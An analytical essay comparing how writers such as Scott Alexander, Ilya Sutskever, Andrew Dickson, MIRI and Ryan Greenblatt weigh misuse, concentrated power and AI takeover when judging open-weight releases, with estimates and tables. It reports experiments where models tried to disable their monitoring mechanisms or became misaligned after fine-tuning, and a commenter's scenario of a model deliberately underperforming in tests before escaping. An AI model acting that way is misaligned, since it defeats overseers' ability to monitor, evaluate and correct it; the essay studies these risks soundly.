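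One objection to shared access is that it lasts only as long as whoever controls the system allows it. Someone about to seize power could cut everyone else off first, but nobody can cut off people who have downloaded the weights.

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards its report proposes, but gives several reasons to think they would still help. A leader acting alone can't remove some of them, such as government oversight. Removing others would harm powerful people, who might resist. Many leaders might also attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity, so safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined person could defeat them.

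The authors also argue that even powerful people have reason to support safeguards now, because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is less persuasive to the head of a company that is already far ahead, who may have a good idea of who that will be, which is a reason to set up the safeguards early.

How much the objection matters depends on how often shared access would fail. If the holder would cut off access in half the cases where B needed it, sharing would remove only 0.25 points of concentration risk and add 0.04 points of misuse risk. Total risk would then fall by 0.21 points, about the same as with release. If access would fail more often than that, B should prefer release.

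The report warns in its appendix that sharing a model may not be enough if a few people control the computing power needed to get the best results from it. This problem applies to downloaded copies too.

### Bengio's global alternative

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, fears concentrated power but also sees the case for openness. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) identifies three new kinds of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he credits open weights with speeding up AI development, including his own group's safety research, and with helping to share power.

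He also co-wrote Casper and colleagues' paper on the risks of open weights, which describes their benefits as well. These statements don't show that he ranks concentrated power above the other two dangers or that he opposes release, so he isn't a documented case of this position.

Bengio's alternative is for the world to manage transformative AI as a global public good. Amodei uses the same term for harmless open models, which anyone can use for the cost of running them, but Bengio applies it to the most powerful AI, whose risks cross borders. A global body managing such AI for everyone's benefit might still keep the weights closed.

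A global body would address the fear that one company or country will control AI for its own ends, but only if the body itself didn't do the same. Belrose's fear that a global pause would lead to permanent tyranny also applies to such a body.

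## Misalignment-focused authors who oppose release

The hypothetical author C put 8 of 10 points of risk on misalignment, and would oppose release if it made misalignment even slightly more likely. People who expect release to have that effect usually point to the difference between careful and careless developers. When a careful developer publishes its best work, less careful people can build on it without testing what they make. If a dangerous flaw is found later, the developer can't withdraw the copies. And nobody may be watching a private copy for signs that it has stopped following instructions.

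Bostrom worried that a close race would leave the leading developers no time for safety work. These arguments against release would hold even if those developers were under no time pressure, because the danger comes from whoever downloads the weights.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander argued against open release in December 2015, days after OpenAI's founders promised to share whatever they developed. His essay on Slate Star Codex begins with a parable set in the 1920s. A group of elites fears that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and mail the instructions to every household. The bomb destroys half the planet unless the builder gets it exactly right, and within a week the whole planet has been destroyed.

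OpenAI's founders had discussed what would happen if a villain, Dr. Evil, used their AI. Alexander thought they should worry instead about a developer who means no harm but wants to finish first. He imagined this developer, Dr. Amoral, racing against Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test his for as long as it takes.

Alexander's first premise is that an unsafe AI is quicker to build than a safe one, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might get if the best researchers join him. Publication removes the head start and lets the most careless person in the world decide when the AI is first switched on, because Dr. Amoral can download the design and run it while Dr. Good is still testing.

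The next premise is a *hard takeoff*, a sudden jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability. Alexander imagined a program that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. He thought this could happen because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only a few tens of thousands of years passed between spears and nuclear weapons. Once researchers understood the basic principles, they might only need to simulate more neurons. If so, giving everyone an AI wouldn't protect them, because very little time would pass between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls.

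He also assumed that control is hard. Google Maps sometimes directs drivers over a cliff, and Google fixes the program. A more powerful AI might resist being fixed, much as people would resist aliens who claimed to have created humans and wanted to correct them to eat their own children. A hard takeoff makes this worse, because tests on the cow-level system reveal little about how its superhuman successor will behave.

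Finally, Alexander thought governments could break up or regulate an AI monopoly, and that software is too cheap to copy for the rich to keep it to themselves. A company could overpower the US military only in a hard takeoff, when its AI improved too fast for the government to react. If that AI stayed obedient, Dr. Evil would be a real danger, which would be another reason not to publish. Alexander would have preferred constitutional government to Google secretly taking over the world, but he didn't think a Google takeover would be nearly as bad as the probable destruction of the human race.

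This last judgement can determine whether someone supports release, even if they think concentrated power is the most likely catastrophe. For B, release removes 0.6 points of concentration risk and adds 0.4 points of misuse risk. B would oppose release if they came to think that rule by one company was less than two-thirds as bad as the other catastrophes, because the 0.6-point reduction would then matter less than the 0.4-point increase.

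In comparing human and AI takeovers, Alexander chose a favourable human case, in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, rules with a superintelligent adviser and there is plenty for everyone. He also relied on governments to restrain companies, and said much less about a government that wanted the AI for itself. Davidson leans towards the opposite view, that a human takeover would be worse than an AI one.

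In December 2015, Scott Alexander wrote that if a hypothetical Dr. Evil managed to control the first superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy", because anyone controlling it was more than they had a right to expect. This view treats misalignment as a greater risk than either misuse or concentrated power. He concluded that AI probably shouldn't be open source any more than nuclear weapons should.

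### Sutskever's plan to become less open

The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces an email exchange from the lawsuit between Musk and Altman. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. Musk forwarded the message to colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, answered the same day.

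Sutskever restated the argument accurately: if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with overwhelming amounts of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He didn't dispute this, and answered that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything would help with recruitment for the time being. Musk replied "Yup".

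Sutskever therefore had a capability threshold in mind from the start, although he didn't say where it was. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email as evidence that Musk had never thought the mission required open-sourcing human-level AI. The quotation in the body of the post ends before the remark about recruitment. The post also says that the founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep its work private as well as a safety reason.

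When OpenAI launched GPT-4 without publishing the details of how it worked, Sutskever said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." In the interview, excerpted on downes.ca, he argued that open-sourcing makes no sense if human-level AI will be extremely potent. He expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. Not everyone agrees yet, and OpenAI itself signed the industry letter in favour of open weights in July 2026.

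People might fear a powerful AI because it could take over or because someone could misuse it. In a 2024 talk transcript from STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, a speaker who is probably Sutskever says the argument for openness is that it prevents concentrated power. His argument against it is that an AI could be so powerful that someone could simply tell it to create something biological, which would be misuse. Yet MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* reports that his new priority was to stop a superintelligence from going rogue. A research priority isn't an estimate of which catastrophe is most likely, so Sutskever has a documented stance, but how he divides AI risk is undocumented.

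### What the 2015 argument assumed about hardware

Sutskever mentions in his summary that Dr. Amoral needs an enormous amount of hardware, a condition Alexander passed over quickly by giving him a supercomputer. Alexander has since acknowledged in Astral Codex Ten that he was writing before he knew how much AI would depend on computing power, and he is now neutral on open weights.

Published weights would spare Dr. Amoral the cost of training, but he would get a system that its developer has already run and tested, and he might not be able to build a better one. Alexander's argument applies to weights only if the published model can itself cause a catastrophe when someone runs or alters it carelessly, or can help someone build a successor that would be capable of causing one.

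The second possibility is becoming more realistic. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a result from Intology, a start-up that wants to automate research. Its software scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI systems can improve an open-weight model. With a huge amount of computing power, it also beat the human baseline. The software was further training an existing model, so the result doesn't show that anyone could build a frontier model from scratch on a small budget.

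Alexander's two scenarios also leave out the possibility that progress is gradual but the control problem stays unsolved. He accepted that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, and rejected it if there is a hard takeoff and control is difficult. He thought slow progress would probably give people time to adjust their AIs until they cooperated, but that depends on the people who run the AIs making the effort.

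### Loss of control outside the laboratories

In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), Andrew Dickson points out that nearly all research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to stay in control and will take at least basic precautions, but someone who downloads a model may take none.

He argues that losing control of a system built on an open model would be at least as serious as losing control of one inside a laboratory, and far harder to prevent. He says nobody has a workable plan for preventing it. He also argues that the danger is growing quickly, because open models are close to the frontier, experiments have found models behaving deceptively, and developers are giving AI agents longer tasks and more access to important systems.

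Dickson was responding partly to researchers he had met in August 2024 at Constellation, a centre for AI safety research. Most worried less about open models than about closed ones. They expected any dangerous behaviour to appear first in a laboratory's more capable models, which would give the world time to stop releasing open ones.

Dickson thinks this plan could fail at every step. The laboratory would have to report what it saw, but even Anthropic, which probably had the strongest commitments, had promised to publish summaries only for deployed models. Experts would have to agree that the behaviour was dangerous, but they already disagree about existing evidence of deception. Every capable developer would then have to stop publishing, because one powerful open model exposes the world to roughly the same risk as several. Governments would have to compel any developer that refused, but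 no government had committed to doing so.

Dickson also doubts that governments could enforce a ban. It would have to cover the United States, China, Russia and the EU, and they would have less than a year to agree on it before open models caught up. Weights might leak anyway, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. Pirated films and sexual abuse images of children are still easy to find after decades of enforcement. A ban that worked might therefore require severe penalties and extreme surveillance, which he does not support.

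He cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humans, so a person who fine-tunes an open model could produce a misaligned one by accident. In another experiment, several leading models, including Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B, tried to disable the mechanisms that monitored them. The researchers had set up situations that rewarded scheming, so the result shows that the models could do this but not how often they would do it in ordinary use.

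Some of his other evidence is really about misuse. In 2023 an anonymous developer created ChaosGPT, a primitive AI agent told to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage. If a future version succeeded, it would be doing what its user wanted, so it would count as misuse by the definition used here, even though nobody could stop the AI afterwards. An author who counted it as AI takeover would have a stronger reason to think release increases misalignment risk.

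Dickson doesn't oppose release. He calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and says he doesn't generally favour regulating open models today. He wants people to look for alternatives while there is still time. He also has no documented division of AI risk between misalignment and other dangers, because he compares open models with closed ones instead.

### Replies to Dickson

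A commenter who develops control techniques replied that it helps if the more powerful developers keep their AIs under control, even when other people run misaligned ones, because the controlled systems can defend against the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources. If this is right, safety work inside the laboratories also protects people outside them. But it does so only if the laboratories control their own models, those models stay well ahead of the misaligned ones, and defence isn't much harder than attack.

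Another commenter noted that releasing weights doesn't provide the computing power to run them. A terrorist would need very little to get instructions for a weapon, but a rogue AI would need a great deal to run a vast number of copies of itself. Release might therefore add much more to misuse risk than to misalignment risk, unless the AI could steal or earn the computing power.

Another proposal was to stop releasing models once they can do AI research or can survive, copy themselves and gather resources without human help. Someone objected that a model may gain these abilities after its release. Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024, and by February 2025 anyone could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model with about a thousand worked examples, which was not possible when it came out. The objector wanted limits based on training compute and on how well the model predicts text. The objection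 applies to every author whose support for release depends on testing, including Amodei, because a model could pass the test and become dangerous later.

Dickson continued the argument in a second post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ...*. The post criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the most advanced models of early 2028 might escape control. He points out that with a one-year lag, the public would have equally capable models by early 2029, many without safeguards. He asks what would make those models irrelevant by then. Closed AI might have become powerful enough to contain them, but safety would then depend on whoever controlled the closed AI.

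### MIRI's proposal to halt training

One commenter on Dickson's first post saw no solution other than governments shutting down all frontier AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, takes a similar view. MIRI (2026) holds that if anyone, even a careful developer, builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. On this view, Dr. Good would probably fail even if Dr. Amoral never saw his work.

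MIRI's proposals therefore focus on whether anyone builds such systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to dangerous advances in AI until development can continue safely. The authors' team, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, says the agreement centres on limiting the scale of training and restricting certain research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) explains that an international body would monitor compliance, though he concedes that verification would be difficult.

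These central measures don't single out open weights, but they would prevent the release of new frontier models because nobody would be allowed to train them. Alexander observes that the few safety groups whose policies are incompatible with open weights present this as collateral damage.

A very pessimistic author has a good reason to prioritize halting training over preventing release. If they think misalignment has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, release can add at most 10 percentage points to that risk, while a successful halt could remove most of the 90. Release still matters to them if it makes a halt harder to enforce. Inspectors can look for large computing clusters, but they can't find every downloaded model that someone is improving with a modest number of chips.

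MIRI's documents state the institution's position, not necessarily Yudkowsky's own view on publishing a model that falls below the training limit. There is even less evidence about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Dickson lists him among people who are well aware of the risk from open models, but that doesn't show how Hinton weighs the dangers or whether he supports release.

Malo Bourgon, whom Clearer Thinking identifies as MIRI's chief executive, has come closer to objecting directly to open weights. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he was worried about loss of control (testimony at openparliament.ca). But when he questioned whether powerful models should be open-source, his example was a model that might help someone create a bioweapon more powerful than any before. That fits Toner's suspicion about why people who fear takeover talk about terrorism. But Bourgon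 may simply think misuse is the better argument against release, whatever he considers the greatest danger from AI.

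## Misalignment-focused authors who tolerate release

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, worries most about AI takeover, but he thinks publishing weights has probably done more good than harm so far. Scott Alexander, who argued against openness in 2015, now takes no side. Both resemble the hypothetical author C, who put most of the risk on misalignment and whose verdict depended on whether release made misalignment slightly more or less likely. Greenblatt thinks release makes it less likely, while Alexander thinks release makes little difference for now and that safety advocates would lose more than they could gain from a fight over open weights.

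### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt set out his view in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* in June 2025. Anthropic had recently said it couldn't rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt expected other companies to have such models soon, if they didn't already, and asked whether publishing the weights of one would be bad.

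He put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%. He also estimated "perhaps 20% expected fatalities" from takeover and other sources, an average over possible futures rather than a prediction that one person in five will die.

The second figure is lower partly because he doesn't think a takeover would kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he wrote later, he estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. Keeping humans alive would take such an AI very few resources, so even a faint preference for doing so might save many of them. If he already held this view in June, takeover accounts for 15 of the 20 points (30% × 50%). One reader of the notes saw at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even slightly. On that view, a takeover would kill nearly everyone and would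 alone account for almost 30 points.

He estimated that misuse of open models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody published such models and closed models had good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year".

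Multiplying 0.1% by 30 million gives 30,000 deaths a year, less than a third of Greenblatt's total. Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size would require an increase of about 0.33%, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more". Deadlier outcomes could make up the difference. For example, a 0.15% increase in the chance of a COVID-sized pandemic adds 45,000 expected deaths, and a 0.01% increase in the chance of one that kills 550 million adds another 55,000. Greenblatt says that rare, extreme events account for much of the risk, and that one attack might inspire others, as mass shootings do. But he doesn't show how he combined these possibilities, so his total is a judgement that readers can't check step by step. He believed it was close to what experts in the field would say, and told a reader that formal models based on expert surveys existed but weren't yet public.

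That reader had calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or 2.36 million people a year at today's population, so Greenblatt's estimate amounts to an increase of about 4%. Another commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* thought the 0.1% was too low, while a third objected that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of willing attackers reduces the risk substantially, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this small.

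### Why he still thinks release is probably worth it

Greenblatt would consider release harmful if it had no effect on larger dangers. He estimated the expected damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. To match that damage, releasing the weights would have to raise economic output about 0.1% to 1% above what it would be if the developer kept the same model closed.

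His case therefore depends on the risk of AI takeover. Researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and examine its internal workings. He thinks this helps safety research somewhat more than it helps other AI research. He also expects open models to make more people aware of what AI can do, which might help them guard against a human coup as well as an AI takeover. But outside researchers may use open models to make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. He speculates that open models might also slow progress by reducing the largest AI companies' revenue, and therefore their investment.

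He doesn't calculate how much release would have to reduce the larger risks, so the arithmetic below is an illustration based on his figures. It assumes that the added danger from bioweapons lasts three years, until better defences or much more capable AI change the situation.

- Expected deaths from takeover and other sources: 20% × 8 billion = 1.6 billion
- Expected deaths from release: 3 × 100,000 = 300,000
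- Break-even: 300,000 / 1.6 billion ≈ 0.019%, or about 0.02%

Release prevents more deaths than it causes if it reduces the 1.6 billion expected deaths by more than about 0.02%. For the same proportional reduction, the chance of takeover would have to fall from 30% to about 29.994%.

C's calculation required a reduction of 1.25% to break even because it treated every catastrophe as equally bad. Counting deaths gives a takeover far more weight than a pandemic, since Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about four billion people, while COVID killed about 30 million. The break-even reduction stays small under quite different assumptions.

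| Assumption changed | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019% |
| Only deaths from takeover can change (15%, not 20%) | 0.025% |
| The added danger lasts ten years, not three | 0.063% |
| Open models cause a million deaths a year, not 100,000 | 0.19% |
| Expected deaths from AI are 1%, not 20% | 0.38% |

Even if Greenblatt underestimates bioterrorism by a factor of ten, open weights would need to cut the chance of takeover by only about a fifth of one percent to justify release. Better evidence about bioweapons would therefore be unlikely to change his verdict. If all safety research combined could cut the chance of takeover by a tenth, open weights would have to account for only about one five-hundredth of that reduction.

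But nobody can measure an effect this small, and release might increase those expected deaths instead. A 0.02% increase would mean another 300,000 deaths. Greenblatt says the net effect depends on "tricky quantitative questions" about outside research and public awareness, which he doesn't try to answer in the post. His conclusion depends more on whether release has a net benefit than on how large that benefit is.

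Commenters gave reasons to think that releasing weights could indirectly increase misalignment risk. One suggested that North Korea probably couldn't build a frontier model from scratch but might retrain a published one to gain dangerous abilities. The same commenter thought COVID had made society worse at making decisions, and worried that a wave of bioterrorism could do so again at a critical moment in AI development. Bostrom's argument that a closer race leaves less time for safety work also supports this concern.

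### Whether safety researchers use the largest models

A more direct objection was that Greenblatt overestimated the benefit to research. One commenter looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and found little, because researchers were using much smaller models, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If small models are what researchers need, developers could publish those and keep their most capable models private. Small models will take longer than large ones to become capable of helping bioterrorists. The commenter also thought that removing biology from small models' training data would cost developers less, because customers who want the best performance choose large models anyway.

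In the same discussion, one participant agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain, but replied that researchers did use Llama models with 70 billion parameters and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones as tools improved. In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, a speaker from the research organisation FAR AI also called capable open-weight models "a big benefit" for independent researchers. That supports publishing some capable models, but doesn't show that researchers need the most capable ones.

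Greenblatt's support for release depends partly on his low expectations of AI companies and governments. He says the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. He also wouldn't accept the deaths from release if he expected governments and companies to handle future AI risks reasonably well.

### Why he won't campaign for release

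Greenblatt calls release "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk, and says nobody should read his post as an endorsement. He thinks advocates can do more good by working on other things. He also thinks a company that released such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

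He asks people who share his fear of takeover not to campaign against release either. By "campaign" he means things like lobbying, writing op-eds or organising employees, not just stating an opinion. He thinks they would be opposing something that probably helps them, and making enemies among the many people who like open models. He also rejects the argument that they should fight early releases to set a precedent for later, more dangerous ones, because they would be starting a large political fight over a demand they only half believe in, for a doubtful gain.

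He still wants pressure on companies to keep any promise not to publish models above some level of danger, or to explain publicly why they have changed their minds. He also wants them to test their models properly and filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third. He thinks strict screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability.

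Greenblatt says that AI takeover worries him most, and he gives no separate probability for concentrated power. He says he won't campaign for or against these releases of model weights, though he leans towards thinking they do good.

### When he would turn against release

He expects open weights to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or once they can copy themselves, survive and gather resources without human help. He thinks releasing models that significantly speed up bioweapons research would probably be harmful too, though he is less sure. He would also object to a release that revealed important algorithmic advances the leading developers didn't already know. But if researchers largely solved misalignment, he might favour open weights even for highly capable models, depending on the danger from bioweapons.

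By his own estimates, AI hadn't reached the research threshold in early April 2026. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on experiments and computing power. He attributed perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to better algorithms. If AI sped up only algorithmic progress, that progress was about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as without AI.

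Those figures predate Anthropic's announcement of its more capable Mythos model, and Greenblatt now expects faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. In August he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* that he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031. A 1.5-fold speed-up would presumably come well before that, so on his forecasts he could oppose new frontier releases within a few years.

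Even then, Greenblatt isn't sure he would campaign against release, because he thinks companies and governments probably won't want to publish such models. He acknowledges that they might underestimate a model's abilities. A commenter described how this could end in extinction if a powerful model deliberately performs badly in its developer's tests, the developer publishes the weights, and the model then spreads copies of itself that nobody controls. Greenblatt's thresholds protect against this only if the tests can catch a model that is trying to fail.

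### His verdict on gpt-oss

Greenblatt applied his reasoning to OpenAI's August 2025 release of gpt-oss-120b. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths in expectation. That is far below 100,000, partly because other open models already offered similar help. He said the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if the others were always at least as careful.

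He had earlier estimated 1.6 billion expected deaths, and reducing that number by about one part in 800,000 would offset those 2,000. He thought the release was good overall and expected Redwood Research to use the model. He said he tentatively supported the release but was reluctant to endorse it because of the deaths it would cause. He was more favorable here than he had been in June about more dangerous models, though his view of which risk matters most had not changed.

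He didn't think OpenAI had shown gpt-oss to be safe. OpenAI's tests indicated that the model wasn't much better than other open models at helping with biological weapons, but he thought the total level of risk mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom. He estimated a 25% chance that people would decide in hindsight that the model had met OpenAI's own "high" threshold for this danger.

One reader replied that gpt-oss did much worse on private or unusual tests than on well-known benchmarks, and that it posed almost no risk because it wasn't very capable. Greenblatt found this plausible. If it's true, the release will cause fewer deaths, but the model will also be less useful to safety researchers.

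### Alexander's estimates

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humans. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential.

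These percentages are the same as in the earlier example of conditional probabilities, so they again come to 20 and 24 points, or 44 in total. The second figure in that example was all misuse, but Alexander's second figure covers partly misaligned AI, AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, a bioweapon that kills everyone, and nuclear war. He doesn't divide it further.

Misalignment therefore accounts for at least 20 of his 44 points. He doesn't rank the dangers explicitly, but misuse or concentrated power could exceed misalignment only by taking up nearly all of the other 24, and his comments make that unlikely. He thinks a chief executive who wanted to seize power through AI would need too many accomplices. He worries more about a government coup, but thinks even that would probably turn out fine in most cases, because a completely secure dictator in a world of plenty would have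 no reason to be brutal except sadism.

His view of bioweapons assumes that the release of open weights will stop. He expects developers to train closed models heavily against helping with such weapons, and governments to ban open-source AI after the first "warning shot", unless it becomes too expensive before then. He would presumably give misuse a higher probability if no ban came, so his estimate is hard to use in judging release.

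### Why Alexander is neutral

Two months later, in his August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called himself neutral on open weights. He doubts they can last in the long run, but would rather wait for this to become clear than spend effort on a ban.

On takeover, he points out that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, so hobbyists with open models aren't undermining a solution that the large companies already have. If the companies do solve alignment, he expects their models to be about six months ahead of the best open ones. Their aligned AIs could use that time to warn people and prepare defences, and he thinks they would keep an advantage afterwards.

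He describes this lag as stable for several years, but estimates vary. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, written in July 2026 before Moonshot had published that model's weights, put the lag at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine months. A shorter lag gives defenders less time. The argument also omits Bostrom's worry about a company that needs a few more months to finish its safety work.

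In a footnote to the August post, Alexander explains why he dropped his 2015 objection to openness. He had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model "could be their own frontier lab". He finds that scarier than the present situation, where the owner of an open model can't improve it.

The footnote describes a new view of what release does, not a lower estimate of misalignment risk. He may also have become less worried about misalignment, but his 2015 essay gave no probability to compare with the 20%. He also seems to expect slower progress than he did then. The essay described a hard takeoff within a month. In the scenario he now considers most likely, AI can do most knowledge work in 2031 and is far more powerful in the late 2030s.

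His new position depends on owners of open models being unable to improve them much. That would change if the models became good at AI research, because a small group would no longer need a large staff of expert researchers to improve them, though it would still need chips. Greenblatt expects to turn against release at the same point.

Alexander's other reason is political. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up all of the AI safety movement's political capital and still fail. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies behind the July letter that supported open weights. This is good evidence that a campaign would use up a lot of political capital, but weaker evidence that it would fail, since Alexander notes that parts of the Trump administration already dislike open models because the best ones are Chinese. Alexander would still support good policies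 that happen to restrict open weights, as long as their supporters are honest about that effect.

He also wants to give supporters of open weights a chance to prove him wrong. He accepts that open weights are one of the easier ways to avoid dependence on a few companies, and thinks little would be lost by finding out whether defenders can cope with the misuse.

### Whether a small disaster would come first

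Alexander's argument for waiting works only if the first disaster is small. He thinks the public resists preparing for a threat but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it has struck. He therefore thinks safety advocates should push for early action only where reacting to the first disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of takeover, because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He expects misuse of open models to give a warning first, when hackers do billions of dollars of damage or a terrorist kills a few people, and he thinks governments would then ban the models.

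He argues that AI will make bioterrorist attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might kill two, and he expects even that to cause a panic. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt between those two stages.

A simple model shows how much this matters. If people attempt AI-assisted attacks independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of no attempt during the *T*-year interval is e^(−*rT*). The rates below are invented.

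| AI-assisted attempts | No attempt in one year | No attempt in three years |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 82% | 55% |
| One a year | 37% | 5% |
| Three a year | 5% | 0.01% |

Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, that would take three years, and one attempt a year would almost certainly provide the warning. If attempts were much rarer or progress much faster, the warning would probably never come. Only attempts that investigators connect to an open model can provide the warning, so the rate that matters is lower than the total rate of attempts.

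Alexander first replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. That is plausible, and Greenblatt also thinks that a few early incidents could attract many imitators. But Alexander draws some of his confidence from bioterrorists' poor record so far. The median death toll in the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that AI may help the unskilled most. The novice trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, but by April 2026 Greenblatt thought that the best models, without safeguards, would probably give serious help to amateurs who were very good at using them.

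Alexander's second reply is that hacking alone would get the public's attention. Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 offer some support for this. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that the model could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks when directed to and given initial access. It completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The simulation had no active defenders, but the results suggest that open models could soon be used for serious hacking.

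A hacking disaster might not lead to a ban, though. The July break-in at Hugging Face gave supporters of open weights an argument, because closed models carried out the attack and Hugging Face used open ones to investigate it. In June, Alexander himself also gave only a 50% chance of a warning shot before the point of no return, defining a warning shot as an event that frightens people about AI safety as much as the attacks of September 2001 frightened them about terrorism. In August he expected governments to act after two deaths from anthrax. If they need a shock closer in scale to the 2001 attacks, his June estimate implies an even chance that it won't come in time.

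Even a prompt ban couldn't recall the models people had already downloaded. If models' effectiveness at aiding attacks doubled every four months and governments took a year to respond, developers could by then have published models eight times as effective as the one that caused the alarm. The ban would also have to bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the best open models.

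## Whether the risk split explains the stance

The simplest way to guess an author's stance on release is by the danger they fear most. We would expect authors who most fear misuse to oppose release, and those who most fear concentrated power to favour it. We can't predict the stance of those who most fear misalignment, because people who fear an AI takeover disagree about whether release makes one more likely. Only three authors clearly provide documented cases, and one of them, Scott Alexander, provides two.

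| Author and date | Stated split | Rule predicts | Actual stance | What accounts for the stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, December 2015 | Misalignment first | Nothing | Opposed | Thought release would help careless developers finish first |
| Greenblatt, June 2025 | AI takeover first, at about 30% | Nothing | Neutral, leaning in favour | Thinks release helps safety research, but won't campaign for it |
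| Amodei, January and July 2026 | Concentrated power first | In favour | Conditional on testing | Mainly fears authoritarian states, which he thinks release doesn't affect |
| Alexander, June and August 2026 | Misalignment at least 20 of 44 points | Nothing | Neutral | Thinks release matters little to takeover for now, and a ban isn't worth the fight |

The rule yields a prediction only for Amodei, and that prediction is wrong. This is weak evidence against the rule, since a rule that held for four authors in five would still fail on a single author 20% of the time. The table provides no test of the other half of the rule, because nobody in it puts misuse first.

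Alexander's two rows are the most useful comparison because many things that vary between authors stay the same when both posts are by one person. He apparently put misalignment first both times, but opposed openness on Slate Star Codex and was neutral about open weights on Astral Codex Ten. Between the two posts, he changed his mind about the effects of release.

The cases are also a skewed sample, because all three authors write at length about AI catastrophe. Many supporters of open weights never state a split, since someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has little reason to divide it into kinds. Specialists in biological weapons seldom say how likely they think a coup is. These missing authors might fit the rule better than the ones in the table.

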